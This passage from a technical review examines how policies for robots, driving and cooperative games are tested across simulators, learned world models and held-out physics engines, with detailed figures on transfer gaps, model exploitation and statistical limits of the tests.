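Tests in other simulators provide better evidence. Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan's standard scenarios, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planners. The other two benchmarks used CARLA, where the other cars follow hand-written rules and can change lanes, and Waymax, a Waymo simulator that starts from recorded scenes.

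The researchers examined every collision in two of the benchmarks. In nuPlan, they found 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios and blamed none on the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as another car appearing inside the policy's car. Four involved pedestrians who followed their recorded paths into the policy's car, and two involved other vehicles running red lights.

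The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers attributed 104 to the behavior of IDM cars, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision. They judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Replaying the human drivers' paths gives a collision rate of 0.61%, higher than the policy's 0.43%, so many of the collisions the benchmark counts must come from errors in the data.

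These results show that the policy can drive among cars it never trained with, unlike the policies that Distelzweig and colleagues tested. The varied drivers in its training are a plausible reason, though the two projects also differed in scale and many other ways. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used some of the same ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Those policies did worse than GIGAFLOW's on CARLA and Waymax, probably in part because they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

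The benchmarks are too short to confirm the 17.5 years, however. Each Waymax scenario lasts eight seconds, so all 44,097 total about 98 hours of driving. Five avoidable collisions in that time is one every 20 hours. The scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, so this isn't a fair estimate of the policy's everyday rate. But even if the policy had no collisions in 98 hours, its true rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as one every 33 hours.

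The benchmarks did not put the policy among human drivers either, although the paper describes the recorded scenarios that way. The cars in nuPlan and Waymax start where real cars were, and in Waymax they also follow the real paths, but IDM controls their speed. The paper states that the research took place entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world will need further work.

### Partners in cooperative games

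Games make it easier to replace simulated partners with people. In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and have to prepare and serve soups without getting in each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play and others with a simple model of human play as the partner. They then tested both groups with a second human model, fitted to separate recordings, that no agent had trained with.

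The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the second human model, they did significantly worse than the agents trained for a human partner. They also did worse with real people, but the difference was smaller. Testing with the second human model therefore identified the better kind of agent but exaggerated its advantage, perhaps because the two human models resembled each other more than either resembled a person.

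Training with a variety of partners doesn't solve the problem if they all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a pool of self-play partners that all made onion soup. When a person started collecting tomatoes, the agent still added onions, which made the soup worthless.

The effect of private conventions is clearer in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. A perfect score is 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how self-play can turn the hint "blue" into an instruction to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. This convention raises the score when a policy plays with a copy of itself, but it misleads any partner that doesn't share it.

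Researchers test for such conventions with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) report a self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They had picked this agent for its good cross-play, so a typical agent's score would probably have dropped more. Their method, Other-Play, discourages arbitrary conventions by randomly swapping equivalent features of the game, such as colours, during training.

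*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reported that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored an average of 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 in cross-play with separately trained agents, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human players. Separately trained agents can still share habits from their common training method, so cross-play scores may overestimate how well they would do with people.

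Testing with a single outside partner can also mislead. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) compared a Hanabi program written by the AI model Fable with an agent trained by off-belief learning. The two did about equally well with one pair of test bots. With another bot, which followed conventions popular among human players, Fable's program scored 14.87 and the trained agent scored 5.19. When the researchers gave Fable a description of those conventions, its program scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot achieved with a copy of itself.

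### Simulated users of language agents

AI agents that answer customers or write code often interact with a simulated user too, usually another language model told what to ask for. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, the simulated user tries to change a flight or return an order, and a program checks whether the database is correct afterward. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated user with real people on 165 of these tasks, keeping the agent and the scoring the same, and found that the simulated users behaved differently from the people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also used τ-bench and concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Both studies are about testing agents, so they don't measure how much worse the problem gets when an agent has also trained with the simulated user.

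Simulated users can still look convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four people who compared pairs of sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated user can seem human in a transcript and still be unusually patient or clear about what they want, and an agent's success rate may depend on this patience or clarity.

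## Simulators that are themselves learned

A neural network can simulate the other drivers on a road or replace the whole simulator. A network that replaces the simulator is called a world model. To build one, developers record what a robot did and what happened next, then train the network to predict the next state from the recent states and the robot's action. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) was an early demonstration, in which an agent learned from predicted experience alone.

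A learned simulator needs no hand-written equations for friction, motor delay or the look of a kitchen, because recordings of the robot already contain their effects. But, as with learned traffic, the network is reliable only in situations like those in the recordings.

### Running on its own predictions

During training, the network can make each prediction from a recorded state. When it is used as a simulator, it makes each prediction after the first from its own previous prediction. Researchers call such a run an *imagined rollout*.

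Errors can build up quickly along a rollout. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of size δ, and the network multiplies any error already present in its input by L. After n steps, the total error is

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

After 100 steps, that total is 100δ if L is 1, about 312δ if L is 1.02, and about 43δ if L is 0.98. A network with slightly larger errors at each step can therefore be the better simulator if those errors shrink over later steps.

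Singh measured this effect in rebuilt versions of the Robotic World Model (RWM), the simulator used to train the ANYmal D walking controllers that fell in all 80 test episodes. RWM predicts 45 numbers, including the robot's speed, tilt and joint angles, 50 times a second. Singh trained some versions to predict one step ahead and others to predict eight steps in a row from their own outputs. The one-step versions had 14% less error when predicting one step ahead, but their small errors grew over longer predictions, while those of the eight-step versions died out. After 100 steps, or two seconds, the one-step versions' error was 2.6 times as large as that of the eight-step versions, and after 368 steps it was 5.4 times as large.

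Video world models benefit from similar training. *PrimeSim*, which generates images from three cameras at once, is trained on whole episodes of its own output. In test rollouts of 61 to 105 seconds, this training reduced the loss of image quality between start and end from 18.3 to 8.4 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity.

These tests used recorded actions, whereas a policy in training chooses its own. When it tries something that the recordings don't contain, the network still outputs a next state, which may be badly wrong. A physics engine with the wrong friction still applies gravity everywhere, but a network reproduces gravity only as far as it has learned to from its data. Generated images may also contain flaws that a policy can exploit, as the redrawn pictures in comma.ai's simulator did.

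### Training on recordings without a fall

RWM's developers released one recording of a simulated robot trotting on flat ground for 200 seconds. The robot follows about 20 different commands for speed and turning and never falls.

Singh's three single-network simulators learned from this recording, which is 10,000 steps long. Training a policy in one of them took 500 updates, each with 4,096 imagined robots moving for 100 steps, or about 205 million imagined steps in total.

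The three policies earned average returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their own simulators. A fourth policy, which Singh trained in RWM's released version, earned only 2.07 there, the lowest imagined return of the four. Yet it was the only one that could walk in the separate physics model, where it fell in 10% of episodes and the other three always fell.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the released version subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, which the single-network simulators lacked. This may explain part of the difference in returns. The 10% figure also comes from a single policy, and two later policies from the same released version fell in 37% of episodes.

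Singh attributed the falls to the recording. The part of the simulator that predicts when an episode should end in a fall had no falls to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the single-network simulators predicted at most 12% of falls up to 0.2 seconds ahead. These simulators would have ended few episodes under any policy, so their near-zero fall rate is weak evidence of exploitation.

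Singh found better evidence by measuring how far each policy's imagined states and commands lay from the training data. For the three failed policies, this distance was 6.6 to 7.9 times that of a trusted walking policy trained by RWM's developers, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released version. The failed policies had achieved high returns in regions where the simulators had almost no data, which Singh describes as model exploitation.

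### Accurate simulators that gave bad policies

Singh tried more varied data as a remedy, generating 6 million steps in the physics model, or about 33 hours of motion. A little over half came from the trusted policy, a quarter from 22 earlier policies, and the rest from heavily disturbed or random movement. Singh then trained some new simulators on all of this data and others on 10,000 steps of it.

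The table compares some of them with the released version on physics data that none had trained on. Errors are in standard deviations of the predicted quantities. The last column shows how often the trusted policy, which almost never fell in the physics model, fell inside each simulator.

| Simulator | Error after 1 step | After 8 steps | After 100 steps | After 368 steps | Trusted policy's falls |
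|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released version | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| 6 million steps | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| 6 million steps, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.130 | 0.206 | 0.432 | 8.321 | 53% |

The simulator in the third row predicted the first two seconds of motion better than the released version did. But a policy that walks well in the physics model fell in 39% of its episodes in that simulator. Singh trained policies in two of the new simulators, and none of the policies walked.

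RWM's developers also report training on 6 million steps, so this doesn't show that 6 million are too few. Singh found two design mistakes in the new simulators, which gave too little weight to quantities such as body tilt and had trained on only about a tenth of the data, or a fifth in the longer run.

Singh therefore went back to the released version, trained it a little further on data from the physics model, and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small adjustments were enough to stop the simulator from producing walking policies. The three copies with the lowest short-range error all produced policies that failed.

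Running the trusted policy inside each simulator worked much better as a check. The better it followed its commands there, the better newly trained policies tended to walk in the physics model (rank correlation of about 0.8). This was a secondary result, and Singh's planned main comparisons were inconclusive. All the simulators also descended from the one in which the trusted policy works, so the check may measure only how far each copy had moved from that original. A team building its first simulator may not have a trusted policy.

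Running a trusted policy in a simulator can reveal that the simulator scores good behaviour too low. It is less useful for finding situations where bad behaviour scores well, because a good policy rarely reaches them.

Singh did the audit alone, on one robot with one gait, and nobody else has reproduced it. The recording was simulated, Singh built the physics model by hand, and no policy ran on hardware. Training was short, so even the better policies fell often. The audit shows how badly a world model can mislead its users, but not how common this is, because it covers only one case.

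### A much smaller gap in PrimeSim

PrimeSim's developers found almost no gap after training a policy in their world model. They built the model by training a general video generator on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. They tested on ten tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark with its own physics simulator.

The first test used eight finished policies, whose success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked them correctly, and its estimates were all within 7 percentage points of the LIBERO rates. A comparison model, built from the same video generator but adapted only to LIBERO, underestimated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. So a learned simulator can also underestimate success rates, at least for policies that were not trained in it.

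The developers then trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows its success rate before and after.

| Where they measured success | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In PrimeSim | 60.1% | 71.9% | +11.8 points |
| In LIBERO's physics simulator | 61.7% | 73.2% | +11.5 points |

If the policy had improved mainly by exploiting PrimeSim, its success rate should have risen much more there than in LIBERO. It rose by nearly the same amount in both. If each rate comes from 300 episodes, as in the first experiment, its margin of error is about 5 points, so PrimeSim could still have overstated the improvement by a few points.

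One likely reason this went so much better than Singh's experiment is that the policy had less opportunity to exploit the model. It already succeeded in most attempts, and the developers deliberately kept the extra training short, so it probably stayed close to behaviour that the model had data on. Singh's policies, by contrast, had to learn to walk inside the simulator. PrimeSim's developers don't report what happens with longer training, which is when the robot swarms described earlier began to perform worse in reality.

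PrimeSim also had far more data than Singh's 200-second recording, but the kind of data matters too. When a gripper just fails to grasp an object, a video model often shows it succeeding. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained their world model on both successes and near misses, and its videos showed the right outcome in about 90% of test cases on three sets of tasks. Without the near misses, the figure fell to between 54% and 66%.

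The two simulators also detect failure differently. Singh's fall predictor learned from the same fall-free recording as the rest of the simulator. PrimeSim uses a separate network, trained on LIBERO images, to detect success, so a policy has to produce images that this network classifies as a completed task. That may be harder than avoiding a predicted fall in Singh's simulator, which almost never predicts one.

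A policy can still exploit a separate judge. PrimeSim counts an episode as a success if any frame passes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one frame in 1,000, independently of the others. A failed episode of 200 frames would then count as a success 18% of the time, and training could raise that share by steering the policy towards frames that the judge wrongly passes.

A success predictor built into a world model can be more accurate than a separate judge. Liu and colleagues compared their world model's built-in predictor with a general-purpose vision-language model that was given the same generated videos. On three sets of tasks, the built-in predictor was right in 88%, 90% and 94% of cases, and the separate model in 84%, 58% and 84%.

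These explanations are all plausible, but the two projects differ in too many ways to tell how much each one matters. PrimeSim's result also comes entirely from simulation, so it shows agreement with another simulator, not with a real robot.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

A common way to keep a policy near the data is to train several networks and penalize it wherever they disagree. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where they are thin. The policy then trains on the reward

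r − λu

where r is the ordinary reward, u is the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The released version of RWM uses five such predictors.

Singh found that disagreement among the five predictors ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error after 100 steps. But it greatly understated the size of the errors, partly because the predictors share most of their parameters and so tend to make the same mistakes. To cover the usual 68% of outcomes, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. Because this factor changes during the rollout, no single value of λ can correct for it.

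The penalty can also be too strong. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty takes away 0.5. Each further step then adds half a point, so the policy scores more by walking on. If the disagreement is three times as large, the penalty rises to 1.5, each further step loses half a point, and the best policy is to end the episode at once.

Something like this happened in the simulator that Singh trained on 6 million steps. Its predictors disagreed more than those in the released version, and Singh kept the same λ. Over 2,000 updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. A five-predictor simulator trained on the original recording did no better. One policy trained in it stood still, and the other fell in every episode in the physics model.

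### Shorter rollouts

Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some imagined rollouts start from a recorded moment shortly before the policy usually fails, so the world model doesn't have to predict everything that leads up to it. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, the full method averaged 82.5% success, compared with 79.7% without these later starts.

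Starting rollouts from real recordings helps more on longer tasks. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a real two-armed robot to pack a phone into a box, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. When rollouts ran from the beginning of the task, the world model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded, and objects in the generated video drifted or disappeared. Rollouts that began from real recordings of the start of each stage matched the robot's results more closely.

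The researchers then compared several ways of training the policy, with 20 real trials each.

| Where imagined rollouts started | What earned a reward | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training in the world model | – | 30% |
| Start of the task | Whole task | 50% |
| Start of the task | Each stage | 55% |
| Late in the task only | Not specified | 50% |
| Start of each stage, as often as full rollouts reached it | Each stage | 20% |
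| Start of each stage, equally often | Each stage | 75% |

With 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the three middle results are indistinguishable. The difference between 20% and 75% is too large to attribute to chance in the trials. Both of those policies trained with short rollouts in the same world model, but full rollouts seldom reached the last stage, so the policy that scored 20% got little practice at it. That policy completed the last stage in 4 of 18 attempts, while the one that scored 75% completed it in 15 of 16. The original policy, before any of this training, completed it in 6 of 7.

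Starting at each stage also means that the simulated success rate is for a policy that begins the stage in one of the recorded positions. If the trained policy finishes the third stage with the lid in an unusual place, the imagined result for the fourth stage may no longer apply.

The same researchers found that a policy's random exploratory movements can also take it away from the world model's training data. Adding independent noise to every command makes the arm jitter, which worsens the world model's predictions. They instead added the same random offset to every command in a short sequence. After 50 updates, success on a simulated bottle-handling task rose from 70.7% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% with independent noise.

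### Updating the world model with the policy

Another remedy is to run the improved policy in the real environment, add the results to the world model's data, and continue training. Jiang and colleagues found that during training, the policy's success rate in the world model kept rising while its success rate in LIBERO's physics simulator, which stood in for reality, lagged behind. After they updated the world model with runs of the new policy, the two rates came closer together.

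Most of the benefit came from collecting the added episodes with the improved policy. A world model trained on 1,500 episodes from the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more episodes from that policy raised the rate to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

The method also helped on real robots, raising average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0% on one robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. In the follow-up project, *WoVR+*, average success over six tasks on a different robot rose from 39.2% to 55.8%.

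That project also compared success in the world model with success on the robot for six combinations of task and policy, and found a correlation of 0.97. The comparison came before any reinforcement learning in the world model, so, like PrimeSim's test of finished policies, it doesn't show how well the model evaluates a policy trained inside it.

Liu and colleagues found a policy exploiting their world model. The robot had to push a cube into a dustpan, and after the first round of training its gripper tended to move in front of the cube. The world model had not learned this situation accurately enough to show that the push would fail. The researchers added recordings of the new policy to the model's data, updated the model and trained again, starting from the original policy. The second policy pushed the cube more precisely.

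On the real robot, success at this task rose from 26.7% to 40.0% after the first round and to 53.3% after the second. On a task with a cup, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then to 50.0%. So even the policy that exploited the model did better than the original. Because the second round started afresh, its gain can't come from training the same policy for longer. But each rate is based on 30 trials, and the second round added only four successes per task, which could be due to chance.

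An updated world model can still underestimate how often the final policy fails, for the same reason as before. After the last round of training, it has data from the previous policy but none from the final one. Checking its estimate takes more runs on the robot.

### Auditing imagined rewards

Several papers from late 2026 try to detect which imagined rewards are too high. For *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 32,000 short action sequences, each with a generated video and the result of running the same actions in LIBERO. They trained one network to score the generated videos from 0 to 1, and a second, the auditor, to flag sequences that scored at least 0.58 in imagination but no more than 0.42 when executed, with a gap of at least 0.20.

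They used the two networks to choose examples for a policy to imitate. Each starting situation had five candidate sequences of up to eight commands, including the existing training example. The best-scoring candidate replaced the existing example only if its score was more than 0.15 higher and the auditor rated the risk as low. The policy then imitated what had happened when LIBERO executed the chosen commands. An inflated score could lead to a poor example being chosen, but the policy never trained on imagined images. Choosing among five candidates also leaves much less room for exploitation than millions of steps of reinforcement learning.

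The resulting policies succeeded 76.25% of the time, 3 percentage points more than policies trained on the existing examples. The auditor accounted for about half of that gain. The generated videos carried little information. A scoring network that used them picked the best candidate 33% of the time, compared with 30% for one that had only the first image, the instruction and the planned commands. With video of the actual execution, the scoring network picked the best candidate 51% of the time.

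Kong and colleagues describe three related methods that apply such checks during reinforcement learning. WISE simulates the same actions several times and discards groups of candidates whose rewards or rankings are inconsistent. HaWMPO estimates how reliable each generated video is and adjusts the reward accordingly. MeRL uses the measured errors to set the length of rollouts and the amount of simulated data used.

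An auditor used this way becomes part of what the policy trains against, so it is no longer an independent check. The same happens to a second simulator once a team uses it to select policies. The auditor learned from a fixed set of actions, and a strongly optimized policy may find new actions that both the world model and the auditor misjudge.

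## Testing a policy in a simulator it was not trained in

A team uses a *held-out simulator* only to test policies, never to train or select them, so it remains an independent check, unlike an auditor that helps to train a policy. Running a policy trained in one simulator in another is a *sim-to-sim test*, which roboticists usually do before trying the policy on hardware. NVIDIA's tutorial *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* calls it "a critical sanity check" against overfitting to one physics engine.

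### Running the test

The team freezes the policy so that the network being tested is the one whose failure rate is in question. Published tests don't always do this. *MASkillBlender* (2026) trained pairs of humanoid robots in the simulator Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo. The policy for one task, Move, ran unchanged and succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. The policy for carrying a box first got some extra training with broader randomization, so its MuJoCo result isn't a test of the original policy.

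The robot, the task and the definition of failure also have to match. Simulators can also order the joints differently. For a four-legged robot, Isaac Gym lists the hip, thigh and knee of one leg, then those of the next, while NVIDIA's newer Isaac Sim lists all the hips, then all the thighs, then all the knees. A policy outputs only a list of numbers, so without reordering, a command for one leg's thigh would go to another leg's hip, and the robot would probably fall at once. *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide for NVIDIA's robot-learning software Isaac Lab, describes joint order as the main challenge and solves it with lists that match joints by name. NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases* adds that the physics parameters should be identical or very similar.

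A control helps distinguish such porting errors from real weaknesses. If a policy known to work also fails in the held-out simulator, the port or the simulator is probably at fault. Singh used a trusted walking policy as the control, and it fell only once in 80 episodes. Zhou and colleagues used RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which have exact object positions. In the can-and-basket task, 16 of the 22 failed demonstrations contained a false contact, and 13 of the 22 succeeded once the researchers limited how fast the engine could push objects apart.

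Changes made to get a task running in another engine can remove the part that most needs testing. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) moved a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton. To get stable contacts in Newton, the researchers simplified the shapes of the gripper pads and the handle, and they standardized the lift after the grasp. They note that the test covers how the policy approaches the mug and makes contact. A grip that held only because of PhysX's friction could therefore still pass.

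Once the port works, the team runs the policy from the same starting positions in both simulators and compares the results. Suppose the policy fails in 5 of 1,000 episodes in the training simulator and 50 in the held-out one, with 4 starting positions leading to failure in both. The team would look for exploits in the 46 episodes that fail only in the held-out simulator.

To find the cause of a suspicious episode, Zhou and colleagues replay its recorded motor commands with one setting changed just before the event. They always replay from the beginning because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once bodies are touching. Runs restarted from a saved state drift by millimetres to centimetres, which is enough to change the outcome.

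### What each kind of test can reveal

A test can hold out anything from the random numbers to the whole simulator. The table goes from least to most independent.

| What changes | Exploits the test can reveal | Exploits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Routines that work only from certain starting positions | Any error in the physics, sensors or other agents |
| Parameter draws | Reliance on one exact mass, friction or delay | Errors in every draw, such as perfectly rigid legs |
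| A contact or noise setting | Reliance on that setting, such as sliding along walls | Errors in everything that stays the same |
| Physics engine | Energy gains, overlaps and sticky contacts peculiar to one engine | Wrong masses, shapes or sensors copied into both engines, and approximations that both use |
| Whole simulator, built by another team from other data | All of the above, plus errors in maps, objects and other agents | Assumptions that both teams made |

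New seeds are easy to run but test very little, though it is still worth repeating the training with them before blaming a new engine for a bad result. *PhySA* (2026) tested a method for making a simulated humanoid move more smoothly. One run in MuJoCo reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three more runs in MuJoCo averaged a reduction of only 7.2%, and three in Isaac averaged 2.2%, neither clearly different from zero. Without the repeated MuJoCo runs, the drop from 59.5% to 2.2% would have seemed to come entirely from the change of engine. Another test in the same paper changed both the engine and the robot's body, so, as the researchers note, it can't separate the two effects.

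### New parameter draws

Muratore and colleagues built a test on new parameter draws into their training algorithm, SPOTA. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train a *candidate* policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets. On each one, train a *reference* policy, starting from a copy of the candidate.
3. Run the candidate in each reference policy's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and subtract its return from the reference policy's.
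4. Average these differences and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average.
5. Stop if the bound is no higher than a threshold β. Otherwise, draw larger sets and train a new candidate.

The average difference estimates the *optimality gap*, J(θ*) − J(θᶜ), which is how much less return the candidate θᶜ gets than the best possible policy θ*. In theory the estimate is too high on average, by exactly the simulation optimization bias, because each reference policy is tested in the simulators it trained on. In the catapult example with 30 draws, the estimated gap was 4.97 metres and the true gap was 4.23 metres.

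Reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy, so a reference policy may do worse than the candidate even in the simulators it was trained in. SPOTA then tries the other reference policies in those simulators, and counts the difference as zero if none of them does better than the candidate.

The confidence bound comes from the *bootstrap*. SPOTA draws many random resamples from the list of differences and averages each one. If Ḡ is the original average and Q is the 5th percentile of the resampled averages, the 95% upper bound is

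2Ḡ − Q

With Ḡ = 10 and Q = 8, for example, the bound is 12, and training stops if β is 12 or more.

When this check uses nine reference policies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only a tenth of the simulated data is used to train the policy that will run on the robot. Muratore and colleagues accept this because a policy trained on all the data would come with no estimate of the gap.

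A policy can have a small gap and still fail often. If even the best possible policy fails in 20% of episodes, a candidate that fails just as often can have a gap of zero. The gap can also look small because the reference policies are poor.

Muratore and colleagues ran each policy 40 times on the real ball-balancer, for four seconds each, and 10 times on the real cart-pole, for eight seconds each. The randomized policies that mostly succeeded on this hardware came from SPOTA and EPOpt, and EPOpt lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The hardware results are therefore good evidence for randomization but not for the stopping rule.

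Every policy had a larger reality gap on the cart-pole. The researchers suspect the cause was a badly worn plastic gear, the small one that drives the cart. They had tried different radii for this gear in simulation, and the policies were equally insensitive to them. But the simulator did not model worn teeth, so none of the sampled simulations included them.

Changing conditions that training kept fixed makes for a harsher test than SPOTA's. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a controller this way on a J-turn, in which a car spins 180 degrees while reversing. On dry asphalt, from one starting condition, the controller had a reported 90.11% success rate at finishing within 10 degrees of the target. In 1,152 trials in the driving simulator CARLA, with varied road friction and starting conditions,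 the rate was 18.7%. Also requiring the car to have stopped spinning and sliding lowered it to 16.9%.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute nearly all of the drop to the test conditions. But those conditions included changes to two of the controller's own settings, the speed at which it starts to steer and the angle at which it ends the spin. They ran 96 trials with each of twelve combinations, so at most 96 trials used the combination the controller had learned. The 16.9% therefore comes mostly from altered controllers, and the unaltered one may have done much better.

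The study's ranking of settings also depended on the definition of success. The setting that ranked worst under the stricter score ranked best under a looser one based on the car's final heading.

### One changed setting

A drop in performance is easy to explain when only one setting changes. *∇Mimic* (2026) tested humanoid policies from another system, InstantTrack, whose training simulator let the robot's limbs pass through each other. The policies scored 0.87 there and 0.75 in a different engine. They also scored 0.75 in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, with collisions between the robot's body parts turned on. That setting was therefore enough to explain the drop, which might otherwise have seemed to come from a difference between engines.

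Changing a setting can also make the task itself harder. Limiting how fast PhysX separates objects prevented cans from flying out of baskets. But when Zhou and colleagues kept the limit on for whole episodes, the success rate of the policy LingBot-VA on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of the 20 original episodes had contained a false contact. Applying the limit only briefly to the affected object caused no such drop, and it changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without a false contact.

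### Another physics engine

By 2020, few researchers had tested whether policies work across physics engines. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies for five standard tasks with several learning algorithms, using 100 random seeds for each combination. They ran every policy in each available version of its task.

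Most policies did much worse in an unfamiliar engine, and the size of the drop depended on which engine they were trained in. On the inverted pendulum, where the maximum score was 200, policies trained in PyBullet with the algorithm TD3 averaged 182 there and 2.4 in MuJoCo. Policies trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 there and 112 in PyBullet. Testing transfer in only one direction could have made the engines look fairly similar or completely incompatible.

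Testing in both directions also helps to tell whether one version of the task is easier. With another algorithm, DDPG, the pendulum policies trained in MuJoCo averaged 17 there but 105 in PyBullet. If a policy does better in an engine it was not trained in, that engine's version of the task is probably easier.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think the failures most likely come from how each engine implements the dynamics. For some tasks, differences between the task versions seem at least as likely a cause. Policies for balancing a pole on a cart averaged between 13 and 26 out of 200 when they moved to or from PyBullet, compared with 76 and 118 when they moved between the other two versions. The task involves no complicated contacts, so engines with the same masses, lengths and forces should nearly agree. In the four-legged "ant" task, most of the variables in the PyBullet version were dummies,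 so policies trained there never learned to use some of the information available in MuJoCo.

Recent results for legged and humanoid robots are often much better. In *GLoRI* (2026), a humanoid policy trained in Isaac Gym to copy human movements, such as washing dishes and carrying a chair, ran unchanged in MuJoCo. It completed 97.0% of its training motions and 93.9% of new ones. *UniLab* (2026) tested policies trained in each of two engines, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, in the other, with 100 episodes per combination. The success rate stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for shuttle runs.

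By the rule of three, 100 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3% in the new engine. The example commands in Isaac Lab's guide run only 32 simulated robots. If each completed one episode without falling, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 9%. The guide states that policies that pass are "much more likely to succeed on real robots", but gives no figures.

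### Training in several engines

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report much less favourable results in *PolySim*. They trained humanoid policies to copy 14 recorded motions in three simulators, Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, and kept MuJoCo for testing. An episode counted as a failure if the average distance between the robot's body parts and their target positions ever exceeded half a metre. The table shows success rates for policies each trained in one simulator.

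| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Every policy performed best in the simulator that trained it. No simulator was harder than the others across the board, so the policies must have specialized in their training simulators. They were trained without parameter randomization, which probably made them more fragile than the policies teams put on robots.

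Policies did not transfer best between simulators with the same physics engine. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet policies moved between them succeeded only 14% and 32% of the time, compared with 60% and 72% between Isaac Sim and Genesis. Lei and colleagues matched friction, motors and other settings as closely as the simulators allowed, but some remaining difference in the setup may matter more than the engine.

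PolySim's remedy is to train one policy in several simulators at the same time. Each simulator runs as a separate process, and a translation layer gives the policy the same observations and commands in every simulator. A round of training in three simulators together took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds in Genesis alone, the slowest of the three.

The jointly trained policy succeeded 56% of the time in MuJoCo. Lei and colleagues emphasize the improvement of 52.8 percentage points over training in Isaac Sim alone, which gave the weakest policy of the three simulators. The improvement over Isaac Gym alone was 6.4 points, equivalent to less than one motion out of 14. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together gave 10%, no better than Genesis alone.

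In a separate test on a single motion, policies trained with parameter randomization in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in all three simulators always succeeded. This supports the view that varying one engine's parameters can't replace training in a different engine, though one motion is little evidence. Training in the simulators one after another worked less well than training in all of them at once, because the policy tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

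Lei and colleagues also prove that training on a mixture of simulators brings the simulated score closer to the real one than training on any single simulator does. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than each simulator is and that training uses the best mixture, neither of which is guaranteed. Policies trained in several simulators, this time with parameter randomization, worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but the researchers report no success rates on the robot and no comparison with single-simulator policies.

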